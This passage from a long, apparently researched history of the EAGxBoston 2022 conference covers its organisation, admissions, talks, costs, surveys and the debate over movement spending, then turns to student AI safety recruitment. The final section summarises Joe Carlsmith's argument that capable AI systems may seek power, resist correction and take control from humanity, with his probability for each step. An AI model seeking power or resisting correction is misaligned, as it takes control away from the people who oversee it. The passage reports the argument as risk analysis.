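# EAGxBoston 2022: A Student Conference and University Recruitment into AI Safety

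## What the conference was and how it was organised and filled

EAGxBoston 2022 was an effective altruism conference held at the Boston Convention and Exhibition Center from Friday evening, 1 April, to Sunday evening, 3 April 2022. It had 950 registered attendees, more than any earlier EAGx conference, and its organisers expected most of them to be students at US colleges. The conference was open to every cause that effective altruists work on. It is relevant to the history of AI safety because students at nearby Harvard and MIT were starting AI safety groups that same spring.

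### Effective altruism, its conferences and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its introductory essay, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes it as both a research field that looks for the most pressing problems and the best solutions to them, and a practical movement that acts on the findings. EA's members work on problems including global poverty, the treatment of animals, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI.

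The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the movement's local groups and runs its main conferences, called EA Global. CEA staff choose the content of an EA Global, process admissions and produce the event. At an EAGx conference, a local team does those jobs with CEA's money and support (the "x" follows the example of TEDx). According to CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, EA Global is mainly for people who already understand the core ideas and are acting on them, while EAGx conferences are for a wider and more regional audience. Vaintrob and Wiley (2021), announcing the coming year's events for CEA in *EA conferences in 2022*, still asked that EAGx applicants at least be familiar with the core ideas.

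Many students became familiar with them through an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion group lasting several weeks. An early model was Boston's Arete Fellowship, described by Baron and Beal, two local organisers who reviewed the city's EA activity in 2018. The Harvard undergraduate Stephen Casper largely composed its nine-week curriculum. Students applied for places, read for about an hour a week and met weekly to discuss the reading. By early 2022 such programmes were growing fast. CEA's *EA Groups Feb 2022 Newsletter* (2022) gives the example of Georgia Tech, where the student group had 8 participants in spring 2021, 35 that autumn and more than 120 the following spring, including 39 on a course about AI safety.

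AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Field-building means bringing people into a field, training them and connecting them with one another, rather than doing the field's research. The introductory reading groups described in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, an account of two student groups (HAIST and MAIA), are one example. A conference can also be field-building if it moves people towards the field.

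### Earlier conferences in Boston

Boston hosted one of the first EAGx conferences, a single afternoon at MIT on 30 April 2016 that almost 200 people attended. *Thoughts about organizing an EAGx Conference* (Beal, Bowen, Carlton and colleagues, 2016) puts the total cost at about $3,900. The organisers kept it down by picking up much of the food themselves and making no recordings. CEA held an EA Global in the city in 2017, with help from local volunteers.

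The next EAGx took place on 21 April 2018 at MIT's Sloan business school, in rooms that held 144. Students from Harvard, MIT and Tufts planned it with Beal, who was not affiliated with a university. In their invitations, preserved in *Email templates*, the organisers told prospective speakers that they could "inspire local students" to think harder about doing good with their careers. Reardon (2019), in *EAGx Boston 2018 Postmortem*, reports that the team had expected to focus on university students, but most attendees were professionals who had heard of the event through CEA. He suspected that this was partly because the event fell just before final exams at many colleges.

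The 2018 conference affected the student groups more through its planning than through its talks. It was the Harvard and MIT groups' first joint project. Baron and Beal credit the planning with turning largely separate groups into the beginnings of a network. Leaders kept in touch, members went to each other's events and the two universities took turns hosting a monthly social. Baron and Beal had both helped to organise the conference, so they had a stake in how it was judged, but the joint activities they list are specific. Some members of the network were already studying AI safety. MIT's EA group ran a technical reading group on the subject and Harvard Law School had its own reading group, although Baron and Beal found almost no technical AI safety research in the area.

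A conference followed at Harvard's Northwest Building on 27 and 28 April 2019. CEA's page for *EAGxBoston 2019* advertised it as open to everyone. The pandemic then began, and there was a three-year gap before the next conference.

### The 2022 team and its goals

The core team was Kaleem Ahmid and Juan Gil in Boston, Rachel Woodard and Rockwell Schwartz in New York City, and Miriam Huerta in New Haven. Ollie Base, Ivan Burduk and other members of CEA's events team supported them from the United Kingdom, and more than 40 volunteers helped before or during the weekend. Ahmid and Gil had both been involved in Boston's student groups. Ahmid had been a community builder at Northeastern University and in the city, and Gil had helped lead the MIT group in 2018 and organise that year's conference.

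CEA's backing had become much more substantial since the days when organisers borrowed sound equipment. In early 2022 CEA offered organisers of large community events funding, guidance, help finding speakers and free use of its software. It also offered to pay core organisers, by default at $38 an hour.

The team's first major goal was to maximise the number of meaningful connections attendees made and interesting ideas they heard. The second was to make attendees as excited as possible about the ideas and community of effective altruism. A minor goal was for attendees to consider eating fewer animal products or none, and all the food at the conference was vegan. AI safety was not among the goals, nor was any cause other than diet, so the organisers were not aiming for an effect on AI safety and had little reason to measure one. The conference could still have had one, since a student who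 left excited about effective altruism might well take up one of its main causes.

The floor plan followed from the first goal. In *EAGxBoston*, their last notice before the event, Ahmid, Gil, Woodard and colleagues (2022) promised two large areas with more than a hundred two-person tables for one-on-ones. These are prearranged private meetings where attendees usually talk about work or career plans. Attendees found each other and booked the meetings on the Swapcard app.

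### How people got in

Applications opened on 15 January 2022. Applicants used a single form for several conferences, including Boston, Oxford, Prague and EA Global in London, and ticked a box for each one they wanted to attend. Organisers and volunteers from the Boston team and from CEA read the applications. Each reader first received calibration training, so that different readers would judge similar applicants alike.

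The screeners decided many applications by where the applicant lived. EAGxOxford took place the weekend before Boston, so they gave people from the Americas priority for Boston and encouraged those from the UK and Europe to choose Oxford. They made exceptions for Europeans with experience in community building or expertise in some subject, and for people about to move to the United States. They also advised applicants who needed a visa for either country to try Oxford, because a US visa was then much slower and more expensive to get than a British one. They sometimes advised people who lived especially far away to wait for Prague, Singapore or Australia. These policies made Boston a largely American gathering, and the organisers estimate that only about 30 people went to both Oxford and Boston.

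A ticket cost $50, but students could attend free and some attendees could have their travel reimbursed, according to the event page, *EAGxBoston 2022*. CEA would also advance the money for a student group to book its travel and accommodation together. The Boston team set aside about 200 hotel rooms for city and university groups, first come, first served, and the groups took them all. A student in an active EA group could therefore hear about the conference from friends, travel with them and pay little or nothing.

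Many attendees learned about the travel reimbursement scheme from someone else only after the conference, and wrote to ask for reimbursement then. Others had asked for money without listing their costs, which the organisers thought probably led to unequal grants for people in the same position.

The screeners accepted 1,005 of the 1,283 applicants (78%), and 950 people registered, which was 95% of those accepted and 74% of all applicants. At EAGxBerkeley, a similar conference that December, 600 of 900 applicants registered (67%), so Boston was somewhat easier to get into. Boston was large for an EAGx conference but smaller than CEA's own three EA Globals of 2022, which had roughly 1,300 to 1,500 people each, according to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*.

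Attendance among the 950 registrants is less certain. The organisers' cost per attendee implies that they divided the total by 905, but 935 people answered the first question of the survey at the closing session. By either count, few registrants seem to have stayed away.

### Students, newcomers, and Harvard and MIT

The organisers expected students because no effective altruism conference had taken place in the United States since 2019, and they estimated that about 1,500 US-based students had since finished an introductory or more advanced fellowship, in person or online. Most of these students had never had the chance to attend a conference in their own country. The team hoped for about 1,000 attendees, of whom 60–75% would be new or inexperienced and the rest would be experienced people, mentors or specialists. Filling the 600 to 750 newcomer places with fellowship graduates alone would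 have required 40–50% of them to attend, so the team probably counted on other newcomers too. *EAGx Boston T shirt design competition closes 6th March* (2022), the team's call for T-shirt designs, predicted a crowd of college students and young professionals.

These were plans and forecasts, and the experience of 2018 is a reason not to treat them as results. The organisers published no breakdown of students and non-students among attendees, so the exact share is unknown, but there are signs that the forecast held this time. Free tickets and group bookings favoured students, and the organisers later wrote that a great many attendees had never been to such an event before. *Highlights from EAGx Boston*, written by an economist, describes the crowd as younger than at academic conferences and credits undergraduates with the most memorable suggestions he received for future work. It seems safe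 to say that students were numerous, and likely that they were the majority.

Much less is on record about Harvard and MIT. Ahmid and colleagues announced before the event that two Harvard College students, Marka Ellertson and Jess Austin, had won a $300 prize for designing the attendees' T-shirt. Austin is also listed as a volunteer. Gil's earlier role in the MIT group is another link. No count of attendees by university exists. The organisers also do not say which groups took the 200 rooms, though local students would have had little need for them.

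Harvard and MIT students were almost certainly a minority of the attendees, who came from all over the country. In March 2023 the president of Harvard's undergraduate EA group guessed, in The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, that between 20 and 50 students took part in its regular programme, with dozens more in its introductory fellowships. If 50 regulars had attended the conference a year earlier, they would have made up about 5% of those registered. Fellowship participants, graduate students and MIT's own members could have raised the local share well above that.

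### Three months to prepare

The 2022 team planned and opened the conference in about three months, for nearly a thousand people and at a cost of about $485,000. The 2016 and 2018 teams had about as long, but were preparing for fewer than 200 people. The 2016 team first met on 7 February for an event on 30 April, and Beal and colleagues advised their successors to start earlier. Reardon and his team, who had three months in 2018, found it impossible to follow CEA's advice to secure a venue many months ahead.

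The organisers' first problem was setting a date. In mid-December 2021 Vaintrob and Wiley could list Oxford for 26–27 March but Boston only for "March/April". The team could not commit to suppliers, speakers or attendees until it had settled on a weekend, which delayed every later step. It then spent two or three weeks longer than necessary choosing among the available venues. The schedule and hotel arrangements were also late, and the organisers later thought they should have launched the app about a week sooner. Answering simple questions by email may have taken up 25–50% of their working time, which volunteers could have saved them.

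*EAGxBoston 2022* gave the application deadline as 21 March, a little over nine weeks after applications opened (the organisers later remembered the window as about three months). In their notice before the event, the organisers asked people to stop writing to them about late places. About 100 applications still arrived after the deadline, most of them not from newcomers. The organisers blamed a small set of regular conference-goers who had applied late to earlier events, got in, and expected the same again, especially if they knew an organiser personally.

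Handling the late applications took at least half of one full-time person's time in the busiest week. The late applications also kept the final number of attendees uncertain until a few days before the opening, so the team had to give caterers, security and other suppliers high estimates and pay accordingly. The organisers urged future teams to refuse late applications, partly for fairness, because first-time applicants who believed the published deadline couldn't have known that regulars treated it as negotiable.

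## What was on the programme, and how much of it concerned AI safety

The conference had 75 sessions, 44 speakers and a career fair with 22 organisations. The sessions included talks, panels, meetups, office hours and "speed friending", a quick way for strangers to meet. The clearest evidence of AI safety at the conference comes from the one-on-ones rather than the talks.

### How the weekend worked

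The conference opened with a reception on Friday evening. On Saturday and Sunday most sessions ran between 10 am and 6 pm, and *EAGxBoston 2022* said the venue would be open for a couple of hours before and after for meetings and meals. *EAGxBoston* lists a general session space, seven workshop rooms for about 60 people each and a dining area for about 800 at a time. There was also a nap room and a quiet working room. The schedule was on the Swapcard app, where attendees could reserve seats in sessions from the Tuesday before the conference. They could join the app only after uploading proof of vaccination.

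*5-Minute Advice for EA Global*, a guide to CEA's conferences, suggests that attendees quickly find people to meet by updating their profiles, filtering the other attendees by interest or career stage, and sending twenty of them much the same message with a proposed meeting time.

With a hundred tables in constant use during session hours, the one-on-one areas could have held about 3,200 half-hour meetings over the two days, or roughly seven per attendee. Some people had many more. The economist who wrote *Highlights from EAGx Boston* talked to 13 new people for half an hour each, whereas at academic conferences he mostly listened to formal presentations or talked to people he already knew. Another attendee, involved in the EA group at Claremont in California, had half-hour conversations with 19 people.

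### Why one-on-ones come before talks

A one-on-one can give an attendee a new connection and new ideas at once, which suited the Boston team's first goal. A student can ask about their own plans in a one-on-one, whereas a speaker has to address the whole room. Kuhan and AW, in *doing 1 on 1s better eag tips part ii*, add that people often think better when talking to someone else and that they get feedback very quickly. CEA's *Avoiding some 1:1 pitfalls at EA Global/x* reports survey evidence that attendees rate one-on-ones among the most valuable parts of its conferences.

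The organisers in Boston recorded talks in only one room, which weakened the common argument that attendees can skip talks and watch the recordings later. A commenter on *EAG talks are underrated IMO* also doubted this argument, guessing that in more than 90% of cases people never watch the recording, so the real choice is between seeing a talk at the conference and not seeing it at all. The commenter still thought one-on-ones were more valuable most of the time.

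Some people have complained to CEA that the most engaged attendees spend most of a conference in one-on-ones, which leaves fewer experienced people at speed meetings and other sessions. This would have mattered more in Boston than at most conferences, because so many attendees were newcomers. A CEA staff member also noticed a slight rise in complaints about a small number of one-on-ones, and CEA now advises attendees not to be pushy about career changes, because they do not know the other person's circumstances.

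### The talks

At least seven of the talks survive as recordings, two of them about pandemics. In *Preparing for a World in which Thousands Can Unleash New Pandemics*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt set out a way to prevent catastrophic biological threats and pointed to work for people with skills outside biology. Ethan Alley described Alvea, a company he had co-founded three months earlier to develop a shelf-stable COVID-19 vaccine that its scientists could adapt to new variants. Its first vaccine was already in a Phase 1 trial. According to the economist's notes, Alley felt he had learned more in those three months than in over a year as a graduate student at MIT. He had learned, for example, that a company would charge $125,000 and take eight weeks to randomise a clinical trial.

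The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene spoke about charitable giving and political animosity. Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute, spoke about alternatives to meat, and the animal advocate David Coman-Hidy spoke about reducing suffering. Joel McGuire of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on how people rate their own lives, spoke about how to measure wellbeing. The institute's events page lists his session as *Measuring good better*.

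The economist heard two other speakers. Richard Cash had helped to develop oral rehydration therapy, a drink of water, glucose and salts that has saved tens of millions of people with cholera and similar diseases from dying of dehydration. Ben Kuhn was chief technical officer of Wave, a mobile payment company that had succeeded in Senegal but expanded slowly elsewhere. Kuhn explained that each new country required local staff and the central bank's approval, and that the service became more useful as more people in that country joined, so it made sense to saturate one market before entering the next.

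### McCurdy's case for recruiting students

The seventh recorded talk, by Jessica McCurdy, was about recruitment. McCurdy had led the EA group at Yale, and CEA's profile, *Jessica McCurdy*, lists several posts she has held in its work with university groups. According to the summary by Nathan and Darnell (2023) in *2022 EA conference talks are now live*, she argued that people in most high-impact careers need decades to build expertise and influence. She said building EA communities on campuses may be an exception, where people in their early twenties can already have an outsized effect.

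A set of slides, *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, gives the argument in more detail. The slides are unsigned, but they share the talk's title and cover the same points as its summary, so they are very probably McCurdy's. According to the slides, one competitor for students, the consulting firm McKinsey, spends about a million dollars per campus per year, while college career offices often give little help to students who want to do good. They also describe university as a critical window, because students have not yet committed to a career, are forming their peer groups and are thinking about their priorities.

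The slides then make the case for students as recruiters. Most people are most influential in their fifties or sixties, but a current student already knows the campus and its culture better than any older professional. A student organiser can also have what the slides call a multiplier effect, because helping several others into valuable careers may achieve more than the organiser could alone. The slides suggest that this matters most if the movement is about to grow or the period is unusually pivotal. They also quote a claim that, under certain conditions, the best use of an undergraduate degree would more likely than not include at least a full-time year of organising.

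McCurdy's slides list 15 schools in spring 2021, 65 in autumn 2022 and, with a question mark, 200 in 2024, along with a dozen campus centres. The aim was for a majority of students at the top 200 universities to have heard of effective altruism by then. The autumn 2022 figure was still a forecast when McCurdy spoke in April, unless someone updated the slides later. It is unclear what a school needed to have to be counted, or whether the movement reached 200.

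### How well the argument holds up

McCurdy's case depends on the multiplier. A year of organising is worthwhile if the group leads other people to do more than a year of comparable work that they would not have done otherwise. The slides give examples of people who later got plant-based meat into fast-food restaurants, influenced $16 billion of pandemic funding or took a job at the White House. These outcomes are impressive, but nobody can work out the multiplier from them without knowing how many organisers had no such successes and what these people would have done without a group.

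McCurdy later presented somewhat better evidence in her slides for *Rekindling the Fire*, a 2024 talk. Citing a survey of the movement and an unreleased one by the funder Open Philanthropy, she reported that university groups received more mentions than any other community-building effort. This is evidence that the groups mattered, but surveys of people who joined leave out those whom a group put off.

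*Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critique of university recruitment, describes one such person, a friend of the writer who went to an introductory talk and did not join the movement. Yet she now has one of the careers most recommended by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Her case counts against the argument both because the group failed to keep a capable student and because she found the career without it.

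How much an organiser adds also depends on how people come to take up the ideas, and the attendee from Claremont heard competing views on this at the conference. Some people thought that a rare few take to effective altruism quickly and then need little help, so organisers should find them by exposing many people to it. Others thought that students with great potential may need the time, commitment and company of a fellowship before they act. A third view was that organisers can judge people's potential fairly early and should then put more effort into those who develop fastest. If the first view is right, a few good events might achieve most of what a full-time organiser could, so McCurdy's case is much stronger if the second is right.

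The proposed growth also meant relying on inexperienced organisers. The slides advise people not to organise if they are still learning the ideas, have less of a track record, study at a university that is already saturated or have another opportunity that can't wait. Following that advice would have ruled out many of the newcomers in Boston, at least temporarily. CEA's standards may have been looser. One critic complained that its accelerator programme for new groups assumed only about 25 hours of engagement with EA material.

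The students face a risk as well. Lorenz (2023), in *Pitfalls to consider when community-building with young people*, is concerned mainly with possible harm to young people rather than to the movement. The openness that makes university a good time to recruit also means that students have less experience for judging what a recruiter tells them. McCurdy offered them benefits in return, including practice in management and recruitment, contact with professionals and a reputation that could lead to referrals. Two years later, McCurdy (2024), in *Rekindling the Fire*, acknowledged that many talented people saw community building as low-status or risky for their careers. She disagreed, but a student deciding whether to give up a year would have had reason to take that view of the job market seriously.

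The argument is most convincing for a student who already knows the ideas well, is good at organising and attends a university without an active group, and much less convincing as advice to an audience of newcomers. It applies to AI safety only by extension, since none of the success stories in the slides is identifiably about AI.

### The evidence on AI safety

None of the seven recorded talks is about AI safety. The organisers recorded only the talks in room 205BC, as one of them confirmed in a comment under *EAGxBoston*, so the recordings are weak evidence about the other rooms but better evidence about 205BC. EA Talks, a podcast that republishes conference recordings, has described AI safety as one of its recent areas of focus, so its producers would have had good reason to release a Boston talk on the subject. A speaker could have refused permission, but it seems more likely that no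 talk in that room was about AI safety.

The rest of the programme is harder to reconstruct, because the organisers put the schedule on the app and published the number of organisations at the career fair but not their names. Their announcements do not mention AI, and the three speakers they advertised were Esvelt, Greene and Friedrich. No known attendee's account or speaker's page mentions a session on AI safety or AI careers, but there could easily have been one, since the subjects of only nine of the 44 speakers' talks are known.

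EAGxOxford had a session of nearly an hour called "Early-Career Opportunities in AI Governance", with Lennart Heim and Caroline Jeanmaire. Heim introduced the problem of governing AI, described the work it needed and suggested ways to get started. Later that year, EAGxBerlin had Mrinank Sharma's *How could you contribute to the development of safe AGI?*, a talk for people who wanted to work on safe AGI but didn't yet know how. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Sharma covered technical research, governance, field-building and support for other researchers. It would be a little surprising if Boston, with 75 sessions, had offered nothing similar.

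The difference in recordings may be mostly chance. EA Talks released twelve Oxford sessions in November 2022, and only Heim's was mainly about AI. If the same share of Boston talks had been about AI, and the seven recordings were a random sample, there would have been a 54% chance that none was about AI.

The private conversations are better documented, although only by the attendee from Claremont, who arrived with a list of goals. These included learning about AGI policy, hearing other people's views on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), and learning about "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, many of which involve AI. The attendee prepared short agendas for the first day's meetings and found them very useful, but had learned so much by the second day that the next set was already out of date.

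Some of the technical conversations were about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. People who knew more than the attendee about transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, were optimistic about this work and thought that methods first developed on image networks could scale to much larger and more complicated models. Other people worked on policy. The attendee came to think that technical researchers and policy people each tend to treat the other group's problem as a black box and hope it will work out.

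This made policy work seem worth considering to the attendee, even for someone with a technical background, unless that person expected to be especially valuable in alignment research. The attendee estimated that they had learned about as much relevant to their decisions in those few days as they usually would in several months or even a year, though the written account also drew on later reading and video calls. Students in Boston could therefore have AI safety conversations that helped with their career plans, whatever was on the programme. But this attendee was already interested in AI safety and sought out those conversations, which someone who had never heard of the field would have been much less likely to do.

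## What the conference cost and what its survey shows

EAGxBoston cost $484,881.86, or $535.78 per attendee, more than the organisers or CEA had budgeted. Attendees rated it very highly in a survey at the closing session. The organisers argued that the conference would be worth the money if it led even one student into a high-impact career, but the survey is weak evidence on whether any student took that path because of it.

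### The budget

The original budget did not allow for nearly 1,000 attendees. Venue and catering also cost significantly more than the organisers had expected based on recent EA Globals in London, although the other Boston venues had quoted similar prices. For its own Boston conference in 2023, CEA faced prices of $65 a head for dinner, $55 for lunch and $8 for a cup of tea. Most large venues require conferences to use the in-house caterer, so the 2022 team probably couldn't have saved money by picking up food themselves, as the 2016 team had.

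The organisers offered a detailed breakdown only to people planning future events, so it is unclear whether the total includes travel grants, hotel rooms or the time of CEA's staff. Their cost per attendee implies only 905 people, and they did not explain why this is lower than the 950 who registered. Dividing the total by all 950 would still give $510 each.

Venue professionals told the organisers that a ticket to a similar event would cost $400–800, but most attendees in Boston paid nothing. The organisers estimated that charging everyone would have cut the cost of the conference by only about 25%, which works out at about $134 per attendee. Charging everyone the actual ticket price of $50 would have cut it by about 9%.

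### The closing survey

At the end of the conference, attendees filled in the feedback form together in silence. Respondents rated how likely they were to recommend EAGx to a friend or colleague with similar interests on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 8.99, and 70.6% gave a 9 or 10. The organisers cited an event-industry rule of thumb that a best friend's wedding would score 8. The average rating for how welcome attendees felt was 4.56 out of 5, which tied with EAGxOxford for the highest at any EA conference.

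Attendees reported an average of 9.61 new connections, which CEA defines as people an attendee met at the event and now feels comfortable asking for a favour. The organisers called this measure slightly dubious. They gave the example of one attendee who might report two connections, both with people she plans to start an organisation with, and another who might report ten after singing Queen songs at the afterparty. They also suspected the pandemic had raised the number, because many attendees had discovered effective altruism during it and had few chances to meet anyone.

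Almost everyone answered the first question, but many people stopped partway through, and some questions got only about 50 answers. The organisers did not publish how many answers each average used, so the figures for connections and welcome could come from far fewer people than the 935 who started.

The people who kept answering were also unrepresentative. Only 26.64% of respondents said they were female, whereas about 45% of attendees had said so on their application forms. This gap is very unlikely to be a coincidence, although the organisers suggested it might be. A share of 26.64% is possible only with at least 214 answers, and a random sample of that size would almost never miss the true share by 18 percentage points. Women must have been less likely to reach or answer the question, and it is unknown whether the people who dropped out liked the conference less.

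In the survey, attendees rated how motivated the conference had made them to pursue a high-impact project or career, and the organisers described the scores as satisfactorily high. But even a complete survey would have measured only how people felt after an exciting weekend, and a student who was sincerely motivated then could still have done nothing about it by the summer.

### Could one career pay for the conference?

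The organisers valued a young person's full commitment to a high-impact career at about $1 million, because a typical graduate might earn about that much in a lifetime. They considered this conservative. To justify its cost at that value, the conference needed to produce about half of one such career, or 0.05% of a career per attendee. The organisers' own figure was 0.1% per attendee, or roughly one career, which leaves some margin. They thought an effect of this size was likely, given what attendees had reported.

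Lifetime earnings are a strange measure of the benefit, though, because they roughly reflect what employers would pay for the graduate's work in an ordinary career, which the graduate gives up by switching. If the ordinary career is worth $1 million, the new one has to be worth $2 million for the switch to gain $1 million. The organisers believed that a high-impact career might be worth orders of magnitude more than its salary. If so, their figure is far too low, but a graduate's expected earnings are not evidence for that belief.

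The benefits would also arrive over decades, but CEA paid for the conference in 2022. At a discount rate of 5%, a million dollars spread evenly over the next 40 years would have been worth only about $430,000 that year, so one career would not quite cover the cost.

The calculation also counts only careers that would not have happened without the conference. Many attendees had already finished a fellowship or joined a student group, and some would have ended up in the same jobs anyway. Double counting is also a risk, because if a student changes plans after a fellowship, a conference and an internship, the organisers of all three could each take full credit for the career.

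Finally, some commitments lapse. Suppose the conference was decisive for one in ten of the people who committed to a high-impact career that weekend, and half of those people kept their commitment. The conference would then need about ten commitments to break even. If each lasting change was worth $100,000 instead of $1 million, it would need 97 commitments, or more than a tenth of the attendees. Ten seems quite plausible for a conference of this size, but 97 would be remarkable.

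The organisers acknowledged that the value of a career is hard to estimate and that a commitment can lead to many outcomes, some of them worthless. They also noted that attendees might pledge to donate part of their income, start local groups, help with future events or become less likely to burn out, and that their calculation left out these benefits. The conference may well have broken even once these are included, but nobody has counted how many careers it changed.

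### What attendees of other conferences did later

Surveys taken months after a conference give better evidence on careers. For *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, Base (2023) surveyed about 500 people three to eight months after they had attended an EAGx conference or smaller retreat in the second half of 2022. Base gave 50 points for starting a project in one of the movement's cause areas, 20 for getting a job, internship or full-time grant, and 1 for meeting someone who inspired the attendee to take an opportunity more seriously. He then adjusted each score for how likely the respondent thought the outcome would have been without the event.

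The three highest-scoring stories from each event accounted for 20–55% of its points. One EAGxSingapore attendee credited the event with their funding for independent research on AI alignment, and with the courage to apply to SERI MATS, a research training programme that later accepted them. Base warned that the distribution was lopsided partly because he had designed his scale expecting a few outcomes to matter most. He also found that attendees reported about as many connections months later as at the end of the event. This makes Boston's 9.61 a little more credible as a count of contacts, though not as a measure of what they led to.

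Fodor and Tidmarsh, who worked on EAGxAustralia 2023, asked attendees about their attitudes and recent behaviour instead of asking them to judge the conference. They surveyed attendees before the conference and six months after it, and put the same questions to people on the movement's Australian mailing list who had not attended. The 20 numerical measures included how many EA events people attended, how important they considered AI risk and when they had last applied for a job at an EA organisation. The only significant difference was in donations, which fell in the comparison group. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this difference was spurious because a few large donors who gave once a year explained most of it.

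This study is a useful check on closing surveys, but only 78 people completed both rounds. Another researcher calculated that a study of this size would have about a 23% chance of detecting a small effect, and that raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 people in each group. The two groups also differed from the start, and the attendees were probably younger. Most importantly, an average over a few dozen attendees could easily miss the one or two who changed careers, and CEA believes these people account for much of a conference's value.

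CEA still relies largely on individual stories. In its follow-ups to the 2024 conferences, one attendee of EA Global in the Bay Area reported meeting the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applying and becoming a fellow. Another talked to people from AI safety organisations, applied for several jobs and was eventually offered the job of chief operating officer at a small field-building organisation. Only about 5–10% of attendees answer these follow-ups, so the stories show that conferences sometimes change careers but can't be used to estimate how often. *CEA is growing again*, a progress report from February 2026, puts the growth in engagement with CEA's programmes during 2025 at 20–25%, but this measures participation rather than what people went on to do.

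### Comparisons with other conferences

The closest comparison is EAGxBerkeley in December 2022, which was also mainly for US college students. Its scores were somewhat lower than Boston's, although only 34% of attendees answered its survey. Its organisers complained about the venue's minimum catering spend but did not publish a total cost. EAGxNYC in August 2023 had more connections per person than any previous US event, but its organisers considered the cost per connection high, which they blamed on the price of renting a New York venue at short notice. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (Herbert, 2026) describes a much cheaper conference with about as many connections as Boston.

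| Conference | Cost per person | Likelihood to recommend | Connections per person | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGxBoston 2022 | $536 | 8.99 | 9.6 | $56 |
| EAGxBerkeley 2022 | Not published | 8.5 | 8.1 | Unknown |
| EAGxNYC 2023 | About $1,000 | 8.94 | 10.9 | About $93 |
| EA Global 2022 (three events) | $1,500–2,500 | 9.02 | About 8.6 | About $175–290 |
| EAGxAmsterdam 2025 | €387 | Not available | 10 | €39 |

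The EA Global figure for connections is an estimate. According to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*, about 1,200 survey respondents reported over 36,000 connections, which would be an implausible 30 each. CEA probably multiplied the respondents' average by the roughly 4,200 attendees, which would make that average about 8.6 connections.

The conferences' ratings were nearly the same, and the difference of 0.03 between Boston and EA Global is not meaningful because the response rates were so different. The conferences differed much more in cost. Base put the average cost of five EAGx events in late 2022, including Berkeley, at about $880 per person including staff and organiser time, or roughly $730 without it. Boston cost less per person on either basis, unless its total leaves out a large expense. Its size probably lowered the cost per person, because some costs do not rise with attendance.

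The average net cost of an in-person EAGx fell from about $845 per attendee in 2023 to about $580 in 2024. EA Global London in June 2025 was the largest EA Global so far, with 1,596 attendees. *A reflection on EA Global London* (Harling, 2025) reports that it also had the lowest net cost per attendee and the highest likelihood to recommend so far.

### The dispute over generous spending

Nine days after the Boston conference ended, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) started a long argument on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Three donors had recently pledged billions of dollars. One was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed that November. Student groups could now offer free dinners, retreats and flights to conferences. Rosenfeld thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile, and he did not single out Boston,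 but he worried that it could hurt both the movement's image and its members' reasoning.

One was about appearances. People, including some committed members of student groups, had asked him whether his transatlantic flights to a conference were a good use of the movement's money. He credited Marka Ellertson, who had designed the Boston T-shirt, and one other person with the point that such spending might drive away students who would otherwise have joined.

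Rosenfeld also worried that money would distort people's judgement. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about effective altruism and then learns that starting a longtermist group would bring pay, travel and almost any resources the group could use. (Longtermists prioritise improving the long-term future, and many work on AI safety.) The student would have little incentive to look for flaws in the argument for longtermism. Rosenfeld had spoken to several organisers who were not convinced by longtermism but pursued the money anyway.

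Many replies defended the spending. The commenter evhub had been put off by the movement's earlier reluctance to spend, which seemed to show that members did not take their own cost-benefit analyses seriously. Jonas Vollmer thought that most members undervalued their time, and that frugal choices such as cooking would often take time worth more than the money saved. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed that frugality had been a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, but he thought it had also kept out people who wanted an ordinary middle-class life. He suggested other signals, such as giving away 10% of one's income.

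Other people wanted more scrutiny. Jack Lewars expected a team retreat for an EA group to do considerably less good than spending the same money on malaria nets. By Rosenfeld's rough figure of $5,000 to save a life, the Boston conference cost as much as saving 97 people. This is a harder test than breaking even against a graduate's salary, and the organisers did not attempt it. Trevor Levin observed that people rightly refused to spend half an hour of a group meeting on saving $10, but wrongly concluded that saving thousands of dollars was not worth a few hours of one organiser's time. In support of Levin's point, the lead organiser of EAGxNYC later spent about 50 hours, worth $1,900 at his hourly rate, looking for savings and found at least $5,000.

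There was little evidence on how students felt about the spending. Harvard's EA group had asked participants at its spring retreat how uncomfortable the spending made them, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average of 18 answers was 3.1. But the respondents had all accepted a free retreat, and anyone put off by the spending would probably have stayed home.

CEA's later cuts are more informative. For EA Global in Boston in 2024, it saved over $260,000 on food and drink at the same venue as the year before, partly by dropping two dinners and serving fewer snacks. Across its 2024 EA Globals, the average rating rose and the number of connections per attendee fell only slightly, so some of the 2022 spending probably achieved very little. Travel grants may have been more worthwhile. CEA cut most of them for 2023 but planned to support more attendees with them in 2025, so it apparently came to think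 they mattered more than dinners.

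## How Harvard and MIT students were recruited into AI safety

Most of the documented recruitment into AI safety at Harvard and MIT in 2022 happened in student groups and began before the conference. Harvard's EA group ran a lecture series on AI that spring. In March the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, lectured on the risk that AI systems will seek power.

### Spring 2022

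Carlsmith argued that a capable AI system would have a reason to gain power whatever its goal, because power helps with most goals. If the goal was wrong, the system might resist correction. He divided the argument into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them (65%).
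2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems will seek power in this way and cause at least a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost control entirely (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential (95%).

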